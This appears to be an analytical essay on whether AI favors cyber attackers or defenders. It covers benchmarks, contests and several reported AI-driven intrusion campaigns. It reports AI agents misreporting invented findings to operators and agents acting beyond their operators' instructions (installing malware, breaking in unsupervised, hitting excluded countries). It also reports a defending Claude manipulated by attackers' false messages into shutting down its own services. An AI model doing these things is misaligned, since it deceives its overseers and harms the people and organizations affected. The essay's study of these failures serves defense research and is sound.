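One false alarm wastes little of an analyst's time, but 1,000 at ten minutes each take 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. The greater danger is that tired analysts start closing alerts without reading them properly and miss real intrusions.

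A wrong automatic action, such as cutting off a healthy server, causes damage at once, but everyone notices and staff can usually reconnect the machine. The benchmarks above provide little evidence of how often AI would make this mistake, because they mostly test models on classifying alerts or answering questions.

The formula for installing an untested patch works here too. If an alert has a chance r of being real, and isolating the machine without waiting for a person prevents damage worth B when it is real and costs D when it is false, isolation pays when

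r > D / (B + D)

Suppose, using invented figures, that isolating a compromised machine at once prevents $20,000 of damage on average. If the machine is an employee's laptop and a false isolation costs $200 in lost work, isolation is worthwhile if the alert has at least a 1% chance of being real. If it is a hospital's main database server and an outage costs $200,000, the chance must be at least 91%. With the company's detector, where 1% of alarms are real, automatically isolating laptops would roughly break even. It would also cut off up to 1,000 employees a day because of false alarms, and the staff would probably get it turned off within a week.

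One way to raise r is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is too costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before acting. Suppose the company has three detectors whose mistakes are unrelated, each with 99% detection and a 1% false-positive rate. An event flagged by one detector has a 1% chance of being malicious. The chance rises to about 50% when two flag it and 99% when all three do. The company would still catch 97% of malicious events if it acted only when all three agreed.

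Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. An administrator who copies the whole customer database at midnight before a planned move looks like a thief to all three. Agreement among the detectors therefore gives the company less certainty than the calculation suggests, and waiting for it gives a real intruder more time.

It makes sense to let AI act alone when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, such as when it adds context to an alert, drafts a summary or briefly isolates a laptop, and to require a person's approval before it disconnects an important server. Closing alerts that nobody rereads doesn't belong with the low-risk tasks, even though it changes nothing on the network, because the AI is deciding alone whether to ignore an intruder. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* calls ignoring an intruder the most expensive error in security.

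### How Hugging Face noticed an intruder

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI helped catch them. The company uses a language model to separate real problems from daily noise in its security signals, and the connection between several of these signals revealed the break-in.

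In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer uses the case to argue that AI will favor defenders in the long run. He thinks AI is good at recognizing patterns quickly in huge amounts of data, which defense depends on, but bad at the creativity and deception needed to attack important targets. He also says Hugging Face detected the intruders "almost instantly".

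According to Hugging Face, the agents collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The security news site CyberScoop judged that detection worked but came too late to prevent the loss. Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the delay was in getting a person's attention, which a more accurate model would not have fixed.

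The delay mattered because the agents worked fast. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. At that rate, an intruder takes about a dozen actions in five minutes and nearly 8,000 in a weekend.

All this activity also gave Hugging Face many chances to notice the attack. Axelsson's calculation assumed that each intrusion affects a single event, but this one affected many. A detector that flagged only one in 1,000 of the agents' actions would still have raised about 18 alarms, and the defender needs only one success to detect an attack. Maschmeyer argues that trying so many things at once is almost certain to alert the victim. But the volume also made it harder to see what the agents had achieved. Hugging Face said the path that worked was hidden among thousands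 of failed attempts, and its staff had to connect weak signals from several systems while the attack was still going on.

AI made a clearer difference in the investigation. Hugging Face had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. This was a false positive in the middle of an investigation, with a defender's requests blocked as if they came from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

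In Hugging Face's account, AI sorts signals and analyzes logs, and the system pages a responder when something is serious. The account doesn't mention AI disconnecting machines or changing passwords on its own. People can also misjudge a true alert. On June 27, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Pausing a test probably does little harm beyond the delay, so by the formula above, even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified it.

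## What happens when the same AI both attacks and defends?

Most studies test AI attackers and AI defenders separately, on different systems and with different definitions of success. *Cybersecurity AI* argued for testing them together and reported an experiment that did so. The experiment used Cyber Mayhem, a contest from the training company Hack The Box in which two teams receive identical computers with security flaws. Each team has fifteen minutes to protect its own machine and break into the other team's.

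Both teams in each match ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. A team could earn up to 300 points for stealing "flags", files that prove how far an intruder got, and up to 200 for keeping its own services available. Across 23 matches, or 46 team deployments, the attacking agent gained access in 13 deployments (28.3%) and the defending agent patched at least one flaw in 25 (54.3%). If the two rates were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

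### How the defenders' lead disappears

A company wants its systems patched, but it also wants them running and free of intruders. The researchers therefore recounted defensive successes under two stricter definitions. The intervals in the table show which underlying success rates fit each result reasonably well.

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
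| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Defender patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| The same, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost points for downtime. Defending agents often changed settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote logins, and broke something in the process. But seven of the 21 teams that patched nothing also lost points for downtime, so patching can't explain all of it.

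Attackers got into four of the remaining 11 machines. In one match, a web page inserted visitors' email addresses into a template without checking them, which let an attacker read files on the server. Team 1's defender fixed this flaw and two others before Team 2's attacker could use them. Team 2's defender also fixed the template flaw and kept its machine running, but Team 1's attacker had already got in through the flaw.

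Whether a defender patched at least one flaw is a weak measure of defense. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing (24%). Patching may still have helped, since an obvious flaw is easier for both sides to find and some patches came too late.

In ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, both teams had the same number of points for flags, and the team with better uptime won. The other twelve matches were draws.

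The strictest definition may be too strict, because a team that patched nothing fails it even if nobody broke in and its services never went down. This happened to eleven teams. Together with the seven in the table, 18 of the 46 teams (39%) had neither an intrusion nor any downtime, which is more than the attackers' 28%. However, the unpatched machines would have been just as vulnerable to the next attacker.

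### Does no clear winner mean the sides are equal?

The paper concludes that claims of an inherent attacker advantage "remain empirically unsubstantiated", because neither stricter definition produced a statistically significant difference. But failing to find a significant difference in 46 cases doesn't show that the sides are equal. Under the strictest definition, the attackers' success rate was 13 percentage points higher than the defenders', with an interval from 4 points in the defenders' favor to 30 in the attackers' favor. With the uptime requirement alone, the interval runs from 14 points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers' favor.

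If the true rates were 28% and 15%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference at most about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would have taken about 150 deployments. The researchers also deliberately chose a test that makes differences harder to find. This strengthens the first result, in which defenders were ahead, but makes the later failure to find a difference less informative.

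The rules helped defenders. Defending agents had full administrator access to their own machines, while attacking agents got only an address and weren't allowed to guess passwords. Fifteen minutes was often too short for an attack with several steps. The attackers' software also had trouble opening a command line on the other machine, so people had to suggest workarounds. Defenders were also limited. They couldn't change passwords or block all incoming connections, and they had only fifteen minutes to learn an unfamiliar system. People sometimes had to redirect them as well.

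The contest didn't test whether attackers benefit from being able to retry, because each attacker had only one target. At a 28% success rate, an attacker who could try ten such machines would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one. Running a team cost about $4 per match.

The researchers urge defenders to adopt the software that ran the agents, and two of them are affiliated with its maker, Alias Robotics. Hack The Box closed the contest in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment there with newer models. The results are evidence against the idea that attackers automatically have the advantage whenever both sides use the same AI, but there are too few of them to show that the two sides are evenly matched, even in a fifteen-minute contest.

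### The same model with different tools

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared attack and defense on 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems. Companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for the report of each flaw. Eight agents had up to three tries at each of three tasks. In Detect, an agent had to find a flaw without being told where it was and write an exploit for it. In the other two tasks, the agent received a description of the flaw, which it had to exploit in Exploit and fix in Patch.

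One of the systems was Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which let users delete another organization's projects. To pass the Exploit task, an agent had to delete such a project. A successful patch added a condition to one database command so that it deleted a project only if the project belonged to the user's organization.

| Model and tools | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
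| o3 with a simple custom agent | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking mode) with a simple custom agent | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

The custom agent could only run commands, while Codex and Claude Code came with tools for reading and editing code. Claude was better at patching than exploiting with those tools, but slightly better at exploiting when it could only run commands. So whether a model favors attack or defense depends partly on its tools. Codex with o3 refused to continue in 14% of cases for safety reasons, which may have lowered its attack score, but a criminal could choose a model that refuses less often.

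The patch scores are probably too high. A working exploit is proof that the attack works, as *CWE-bench* (2026) points out, but blocking one exploit doesn't prove that a patch fixes the vulnerability. BountyBench checked each patch against one exploit and a set of human-written tests. In the repair studies with similar checks, about 40% of the patches that passed were rejected on closer examination. If the same share failed here, Codex's 90% patch score would fall to 54%, not far above its exploit score.

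Attacking each new patch, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Their attacking agent's success rate didn't fall sharply after its first bypass, and in four runs it still found new bypasses in the fourth and final round. Better models don't remove the problem either. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) compared three Claude models, from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, on 112 flaws. The share of patches that stopped the exploit approached its maximum, while the share that passed the developers' own tests improved but remained much lower.

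Detection, which both sides depend on, was the agents' weakest skill in 2025. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which copied the benchmark's results page in December 2025, lists the same scores for o3 and Claude Code. By July 2026, the detection tool in *Antiproof* (2026) had found 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws. The best earlier result its developers knew of was 20%. However, the tool only had to report the right flaw, while Detect requires an exploit. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

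Newer benchmark scores don't show whether this progress helps attackers or defenders more. The best model on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) scored 80% in November, but the benchmark combines finding and patching flaws in one score and has no corresponding score for attacks.

### Defending a whole network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6 against itself on practice networks. They also tried a smaller defender, alias2-mini, which a company could run on its own hardware. Their summary reports that AI defenders cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55%, but several results in their tables are worse for the defenders than that.

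| Network | Defender | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One agent on one web server | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags |
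| Company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 machines |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 machines |
| Military exercise | Either model | 16 machines | 0 machines |

The results of protecting a single machine illustrate why defenders need to cover every vulnerable machine. On the six-machine network, the defender secured its web server within five minutes, but the attacker exploited the same flaw in an identical server next to it. On the larger network, protecting one of ten identical web servers made almost no difference.

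The zeros on the 30-machine network also overstate the defenders' success. The defenders blocked incoming connections by default, which made every server unreachable, even to legitimate users. The experiment counted stolen flags but not uptime, so it didn't penalize them for this, whereas a real company that did the same would have taken itself offline.

On the company network, the Claude defender changed every user's password and blocked the attacker's address after 6,192 password guesses. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system unchanged. The attacker logged in there, searched the records and found the defender's commands, which included a new administrator password. The attacker used that password to take over the network. The defense still slowed and limited the attack, which took twelve hours instead of four and reached six machines instead of eleven. alias2-mini,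 defending the same network, noticed the attacker sooner but changed no passwords, and it locked itself out after four hours.

In the military exercise, the Claude defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. But the attacker made no progress against alias2-mini either, even though that model put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were there from the start, had done the most to keep the attacker out. The comparison with the undefended network is also uneven, because the attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 machines there, while both trials with a defender ended within seven hours.

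Defenders on the company and military networks had a 30-minute head start, full network plans and administrator passwords. Each combination of network and defender had few runs, often just one, so luck could have changed any of these results. The attackers were also noisier than instructed, which made them easier to detect.

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) repeats the 0 to 55% figure and reports similar results for two robots. An AI defender, also made by Alias Robotics, cut the share of goals an attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. The humanoid kept working, but the mower came to a safe halt, an interruption that would matter more for a hospital server. The paper also misdescribes the Cyber Mayhem result, saying that defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, when 54.3% of teams patched at least one.

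*BlueSTAR* (2026) introduces a score that counts damage done by the defense as well as by the attacker, so a defender can't get a perfect result by disconnecting everything. The paper's defender uses fixed rules for obvious threats and a language model to connect weaker signs across several machines. In tests on live networks, the model contained attacks that the rules alone could not, without making the rules less effective.

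### Claude against Claude at student contests

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep a company's network running and complete business tasks for the organizers while experienced hackers attack the network. Anthropic entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in a regional final in March 2026. Some of the attackers used Claude too. One of them, qweary, had built an attack system with it (*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, 2026).

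The AI team finished fifth of nine. In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in the same regional contest, and it finished sixth of nine. According to qweary, the AI team kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. It appeared to complete more business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the judges found over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. The AI could attempt these tasks with little effort, but it had no reliable way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

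The attackers also found that they could talk to Claude. On the second day, Claude printed a letter boasting that it had found their command server and several of their hidden ways in. The attackers replied that it had the wrong server and suggested that it check some of its own services and files. After an attacker knocked out its router, the AI team began restoring its services, then started shutting them down again to remove intruders it now believed were there. It eventually corrected itself, but many services were slow to recover. qweary attributes the shutdowns to the attackers' reply, though the router failure may have contributed. If qweary is right, the attackers caused an outage partly by giving Claude a believable false alarm.

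Attackers' agents made serious mistakes too. At the national final in April, one installed malicious software on its operator's laptop, apparently to learn what the software did. The operator laughed and called this the worst idea he had ever heard, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Another agent noticed that a team had installed new software, looked up the software's default password, broke in and shared the password with other agents while its operator was at lunch.

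That operator and a colleague relied heavily on Claude Code to attack Anthropic's team of up to 32 Claude agents. The AI team competed against ten student teams that had qualified, and finished seventh of the 11. The ranking compares AI defenders with human ones, so it doesn't show whether Claude is better at attack or defense. The two sides also used Claude differently. The attackers gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes, while Anthropic's staff gave the defending agents little help.

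## How did AI errors affect real attacks?

Contest organizers can see what every agent did, but outsiders usually know much less about a real attack. Three campaigns from 2025 and 2026 left enough evidence to show some of the AI's mistakes and how they hindered the attackers.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic says is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In July 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked some targets manually and left others to an AI agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

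The third campaign exploited two vulnerabilities in PaperCut, which organizations use to manage printing. PaperCut's maker warned customers about them on August 27, 2026, and an attacker who probably speaks Russian started working on them four days later. GreyNoise, a company that studies attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, counted the victims. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reconstructs how the attacker worked, using files from one of the attacker's servers.

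| Campaign | Targets | Confirmed results | Known AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 organizations | A handful of intrusions | Exaggerated and invented findings |
| Unit 42's hacker, 2026 | Over 460, by agent and by hand | By hand, data from 3 organizations and commands run on 11 systems; nothing by the agent | Chasing flaws that the targets' settings blocked; exposing the hacker's files |
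| PaperCut, 2026 | More than 500 servers | Break-ins at 440 servers belonging to at least 395 organizations | Faults in the attack software; break-ins in countries the attacker wanted to avoid |

These figures can't be used to rank success rates because the spies wanted particular organizations, while the PaperCut attacker targeted any server with the right flaw and could skip the difficult ones.

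### False claims of success

Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results to its operators, reporting passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check everything, so Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how many claims were false, or whether any intrusion failed because of one.

Checking for errors seems to have taken little human time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person could keep up with roughly twenty such tasks at once. But a few minutes are enough only if the false claims are easy to spot, such as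 a password that doesn't work.

Claude also tested stolen passwords on the victims' systems, so it is odd that the false ones reached the operators. But a model that both runs the test and writes the report can still report a success that never happened. Attackers can avoid this by having ordinary software record the result.

At first, the PaperCut attacker's software checked whether it had connected to a victim's machine by looking for a certain phrase. That phrase also appeared in the software's own instructions, so the check could pass before there was any connection. Blackpoint found that a later version required evidence of a real connection.

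The attacker probably wasted some work or missed a victim, because the software stopped attacking servers that it had marked as finished.

False claims also spread among strangers. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the PHP2Shell patches in October 2026. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that most didn't work and were probably AI-written. Attackers can run them all, but defenders can't rule one out just because it fails on their test machine.

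### How much did people do?

If attackers check the AI's work, its errors hinder them less, but the attack takes more labor. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the first use of an exploit, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security specialists, including Dan Tentler, doubted this estimate. One critic it quoted accepted that such tools probably lower labor costs but denied that they fundamentally change cybersecurity. The critic thought defenders might benefit more than attackers because, in theory, they have better data.

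Anthropic based its estimate on the number, pace and pattern of requests. The pace at times reached several operations per second, faster than anyone could type, so Claude must have carried out most of the individual actions. But Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. If an operator tested a doubtful password by hand, the total would omit that work and the estimate of Claude's share would be too high. The percentage also counts every task equally, although choosing which ministry to spy on may matter more than a thousand routine scans.

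Unit 42's division between automated and manual work may understate AI's role. It credits every confirmed success to manual work, but the hacker had given OpenAI's Codex full access to the folders where they developed exploits. No conversations survived because the hacker had turned off response storage. Unit 42 noticed that the folders matched the successful campaigns, which suggests that AI may have helped write the "manual" exploits. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some requests and it had disabled an account it believes the hacker used.

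A person also supervised the PaperCut attack. The files record a user making requests and interrupting a long scan, and Blackpoint says the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation".

Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attack system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts had found on an unprotected server. It compares popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding a flaw and exploiting it "without a human in the loop".

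The server also held data stolen from victims, though some of it may have come from other tools there, which included scripts for guessing passwords. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, and a comment in one file called the project a "pilot". Somebody let AI run this kind of attack unsupervised, but neither Markovic nor Otto gives a success rate, so we don't know how often it got the steps right.

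### An agent that chose the wrong targets

The agent in Unit 42's report worked without help after its first instruction, as far as the surviving records show. In a session on May 7, 2026, it started with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and identified one with the flaw, but the exploit needed settings that this installation didn't have. The agent concluded that probably none of the 84 were exploitable and looked for something more common.

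The agent compared ten families of software and chose n8n, which automates office tasks and had about 647,000 installations worldwide. A published exploit for n8n had 258 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agent took this as a sign that attackers were using the exploit widely. It then sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations in China, checked the versions of about 40, and found three old enough to have the flaw.

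The agent only then looked at the exploit code again and noticed that the exploit needed a web form that worked without a login. The forms it had found all required one. It scanned more than 50 other installations and found no public forms there either.

The agent had twice made the mistake of counting how many machines ran the software before it knew how many met the exploit's conditions. Repeating the exploit on the same machines would have been useless, but the agent lost little more than computing time and could move on to other software.

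Unit 42 says that the "margin of failure was narrow", because only the targets' settings stopped the exploits. The margin depends on how many installations have weaker settings, and the agent's sample was too small to determine that. Suppose 1% of the Chinese n8n installations, or about 250 machines, were exploitable. A random sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time, so the agent could have failed that day and succeeded the next by continuing down the list.

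The hacker's manual successes don't prove that people were better at the same task, because the manual attacks exploited different flaws in different software. The counts are also incomplete, because the hacker had attacked an unknown number of other machines in a batch and deleted the list before Unit 42 found the server.

### Why sorting failures is better than retrying

The PaperCut attacker got much further. GreyNoise found that the attacker used hundreds of AI agents, running OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model instead of OpenAI's own. The first break-in came just under four hours after the attacker created an empty workspace. When the full campaign began the next morning, the agents got into at least 11 organizations in 26 seconds.

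The software could attack 200 servers at a time and retry failed attacks for up to 100 rounds. Fixed scripts handled the repetition, and the AI seems to have helped with the work between rounds. One file, dated September 1, grouped 291 servers by why the attacks on them had failed. The counts below are Blackpoint's, and the last column is a judgment based on its descriptions.

| What went wrong | Servers | Would the same attempt work later? |
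|---|---|---|
| The attack reached its trigger, but the expected output never appeared | 161 | Probably not |
| The attacker's code ran but couldn't create an administrator account | 60 | Probably not |
| PaperCut refused a change to its settings | 56 | Probably not |
| The connection timed out | 12 | Perhaps |
| Other problems | 2 | Perhaps |

The file then broke down the 60 account failures by cause. Nineteen servers had refused permission, at least 17 couldn't reach the organization's central account system, and seven weren't running Windows, so they didn't have the Windows command the attacker used. Retrying that command on those seven would never produce an account.

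Sorting lets the attacker retry the repair instead of the attack. Suppose n servers fail for the same reason, and each repair that the AI suggests has a chance a of removing it. If a working repair then lets the attacker into a share s of the servers, k independent suggestions gain, on average,

ns(1 − (1 − a)^k)

servers. Take the largest group, with 161 servers, and suppose that the AI's suggestions are right only 20% of the time and that a working repair opens half of the servers. Ten suggestions have an 89% chance of including one that works, so the attacker gains about 72 servers on average. The attacker can test each suggestion on one or two servers before using it on the rest. Blind retrying could make 16,100 attempts on the same group and gain nothing.

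An AI that is usually wrong is therefore much more useful when each of its few correct suggestions applies to many servers. But the calculation assumes that all 161 failures had the same cause. The missing output they shared could have had several causes, each needing a different repair.

The campaign's records include some successful repairs. One version of the software didn't recognize servers that accepted only encrypted web connections, and correcting this let the attacker finish the planned steps on eight more servers. In another version, every copy of a tool tried to use the same network port, so the copies blocked one another and the attack failed across many servers at once. The attacker fixed this self-inflicted common-mode failure by giving each copy a separate port.

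The repairs also caused problems. When the attacker added a fallback method, an earlier fix disappeared from that part of the software and had to be restored during a later review.

GreyNoise counted more than 223 breached servers by the end of September 1 and 440 by the end of September 2. The number nearly doubled after the attacker sorted the failures, but new servers were also being added to the list, so it's hard to say how much the sorting contributed. On September 3, the list of servers still worth attacking had 398 entries, and 367 of them had failed or were incomplete. Difficult cases made up most of the list because the attacker had already removed the finished ones.

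Getting into a server was also only the beginning.

| Stage reached | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server | 440 servers | 100% |
| Took login credentials | 280 servers | 64% |
| Took deeper system or network secrets | 147 servers | 33% |
| Gained full control of the organization's domain | 12 organizations | 3% of 395 |

A domain is the group of accounts and computers that an organization manages centrally, so an attacker with full control of it can get into almost everything. In the 12 successful cases, gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise's timeline also lists full control at the first victim, in Australia, but its count by country includes no such case there, so the total may be slightly off.

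The 3% doesn't measure how often the agents failed at the last stage, because the attacker didn't immediately follow up every break-in. The attacker also didn't need to succeed everywhere. Someone who plans to sell network access could sell it for 12 networks and ignore the other 383. GreyNoise doesn't know whether this attacker planned to do that.

### Mistakes that a retry can't undo

The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China, but GreyNoise found 20 victims in eight of them: nine in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Namibia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The attacker gained full control of one South African victim's domain.

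GreyNoise treats this as agents departing from their instructions but doesn't know why it happened. The files show that the attacker changed the list during the campaign and later told the agents to exclude Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe from new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 victims, so the attacker may have noticed the problem. The software also looked up each server's country in a downloaded database, and a wrong entry there would cause the same result without any AI error.

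Neither company knows the reason for the list. Russian-speaking criminals often avoid victims close to home so local police will leave them alone. If that was the motive here, the break-in in Kazakhstan could hurt the attacker more than hundreds of failed attempts elsewhere.

On this one point, the attacker had to be right every time, as defenders are usually said to. The agents avoided the listed countries in 95% of their 440 break-ins. To have a 90% chance of avoiding them every time, they would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 4,200.

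A single mistake by an AI agent exposed the files of the hacker Unit 42 described. After receiving a command through the messaging app Telegram, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home folder instead of a separate one. Anyone on the internet could then read the hacker's exploit code, target lists, access keys and records of the agent's attacks. The hacker had been careful in other ways, such as emptying exploit folders after use. Even if the agent had run the correct command a minute later, anyone who had already copied the files would still have had them.

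### Which attacks become known?

Unit 42 could examine the whole operation only because of that mistake, as UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* also points out. Blackpoint learned how the PaperCut attacker worked from a folder left open to the internet, and *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit* (2026) also relies on open folders. Google found exploit_agent on an unprotected server. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* also draws on an exposed server, and describes 66 AI-driven operations that reached 48 systems.

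Careless attackers are therefore probably overrepresented in the evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 AI-assisted campaigns are careless, and researchers discover half of those but only 5% of the 80 careful ones. They would know of ten careless campaigns and four careful ones, so about 71% of known campaigns would be careless, compared with 20% of all campaigns.

This would make attackers' AI look more error-prone than it is, especially if careful attackers also supervise it better. Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, sees a wide gap in skill among attackers. Some get "substandard results" from AI and can barely improve what they have built, while for sophisticated ones it is "a true force multiplier".

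AI may not be to blame for most of the exposed servers, though, since hackers were leaving servers exposed long before they had AI agents. Unit 42 traced its case to something the agent did, but Blackpoint doesn't say who left the PaperCut folder open.

Evidence from victims has a different bias, because victims notice successful attacks more than failed ones. The owners of the 40 or so n8n servers that Unit 42's agent checked had little reason to report a version check. Without the exposed files, nobody would have known that the agent had tried and failed. Similarly, GreyNoise's count of victims covers 440 break-ins, while the list of 291 failures comes from the attacker's own records. Evidence from exposed servers may overstate how often attackers are careless, but it is the best source on how often their AI fails.

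Some discoveries don't depend on the attacker leaving a server open. Anthropic detected the espionage group through its use of Claude, and GreyNoise had been watching the PaperCut attacker's main server since July because of attacks on other products. According to CyberInsider, Google's report for the third quarter of 2026 drew on investigations at victims and detection in Google's own services. The report described a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours.

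These methods miss attacks too. Anthropic can't see what people do with other companies' models, and an attacker who runs a model on their own hardware has no provider watching them. Most of the companies publishing these cases also sell security products or AI, so they have a reason to choose striking ones. For a fairer estimate, researchers could take every break-in that a large investigation firm handled over several months, whether or not anyone suspected AI, and look for signs of AI in each. That would still leave out failed attacks and intruders nobody noticed.

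## When does a failed attempt hurt the attacker?

How much unreliability attackers can tolerate depends on what they lose when an attempt fails. In the case Unit 42 described, one mistaken command by an AI agent exposed the hacker's files, but hundreds of failed attacks seem to have done the PaperCut attacker very little harm.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth V to the attacker. Each attempt costs c, and each failure costs a further F. On average, an attempt pays if

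pV > c + (1 − p)F

which means

p > (c + F) / (V + F)

If trying costs nothing, this is the same rule a company would use to decide whether to install an untested patch, but with the attacker's gain and loss. The table shows the success rate the attacker needs when a success is worth $1,000.

| Cost of a failure (F) | Success rate needed at $1 per try | Success rate needed at 1 cent per try |
|---|---|---|
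| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| $10 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| $100 | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 50% |

If failure costs nothing, making each attempt a hundred times cheaper lets the attacker use an AI that is right a hundred times less often. If each failure costs $100, the same saving barely lowers the success rate the attacker needs. So cheap, unreliable AI is most useful to attackers who already lost little when an attempt failed.

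### Profit from a 0.07% success rate

In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran an experiment that came very close to the break-even point. Working only in simulation, they had GPT-5 make one attempt to attack each of 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Anyone can copy the ledger and test an attack on the copy, so a failed attempt alerts nobody.

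GPT-5 produced two working exploits, worth $3,694 together, and the runs cost $3,476. Its success rate was 0.070%, and it needed 0.066% to break even. If each failed run had cost an extra eight cents, the profit would have disappeared. The profit also depended on luck, because one exploit was worth about $2,500. Without it, the search would have lost more than $2,000. But Xiao and colleagues estimated that the same budget bought 3.4 times as many successful exploits as it had six months earlier.

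*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. The result is discouraging for an attacker who needs a high success rate, but an agent with a 1% success rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing all 110 attempts, and GPT-5 made its small profit with a success rate below 0.1%.

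Paying more for a model doesn't always help. On *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploits at $0.37 per case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the three, with 42.3% at $4.45, but an attacker who loses little by failing might still prefer DeepSeek.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures and invented findings barely limit an attacker who wants to profit from many victims, because a massive number of attempts can be profitable even if few succeed. This is true only if the average attempt makes money. If the average attempt loses a dollar, a million attempts lose about a million dollars.

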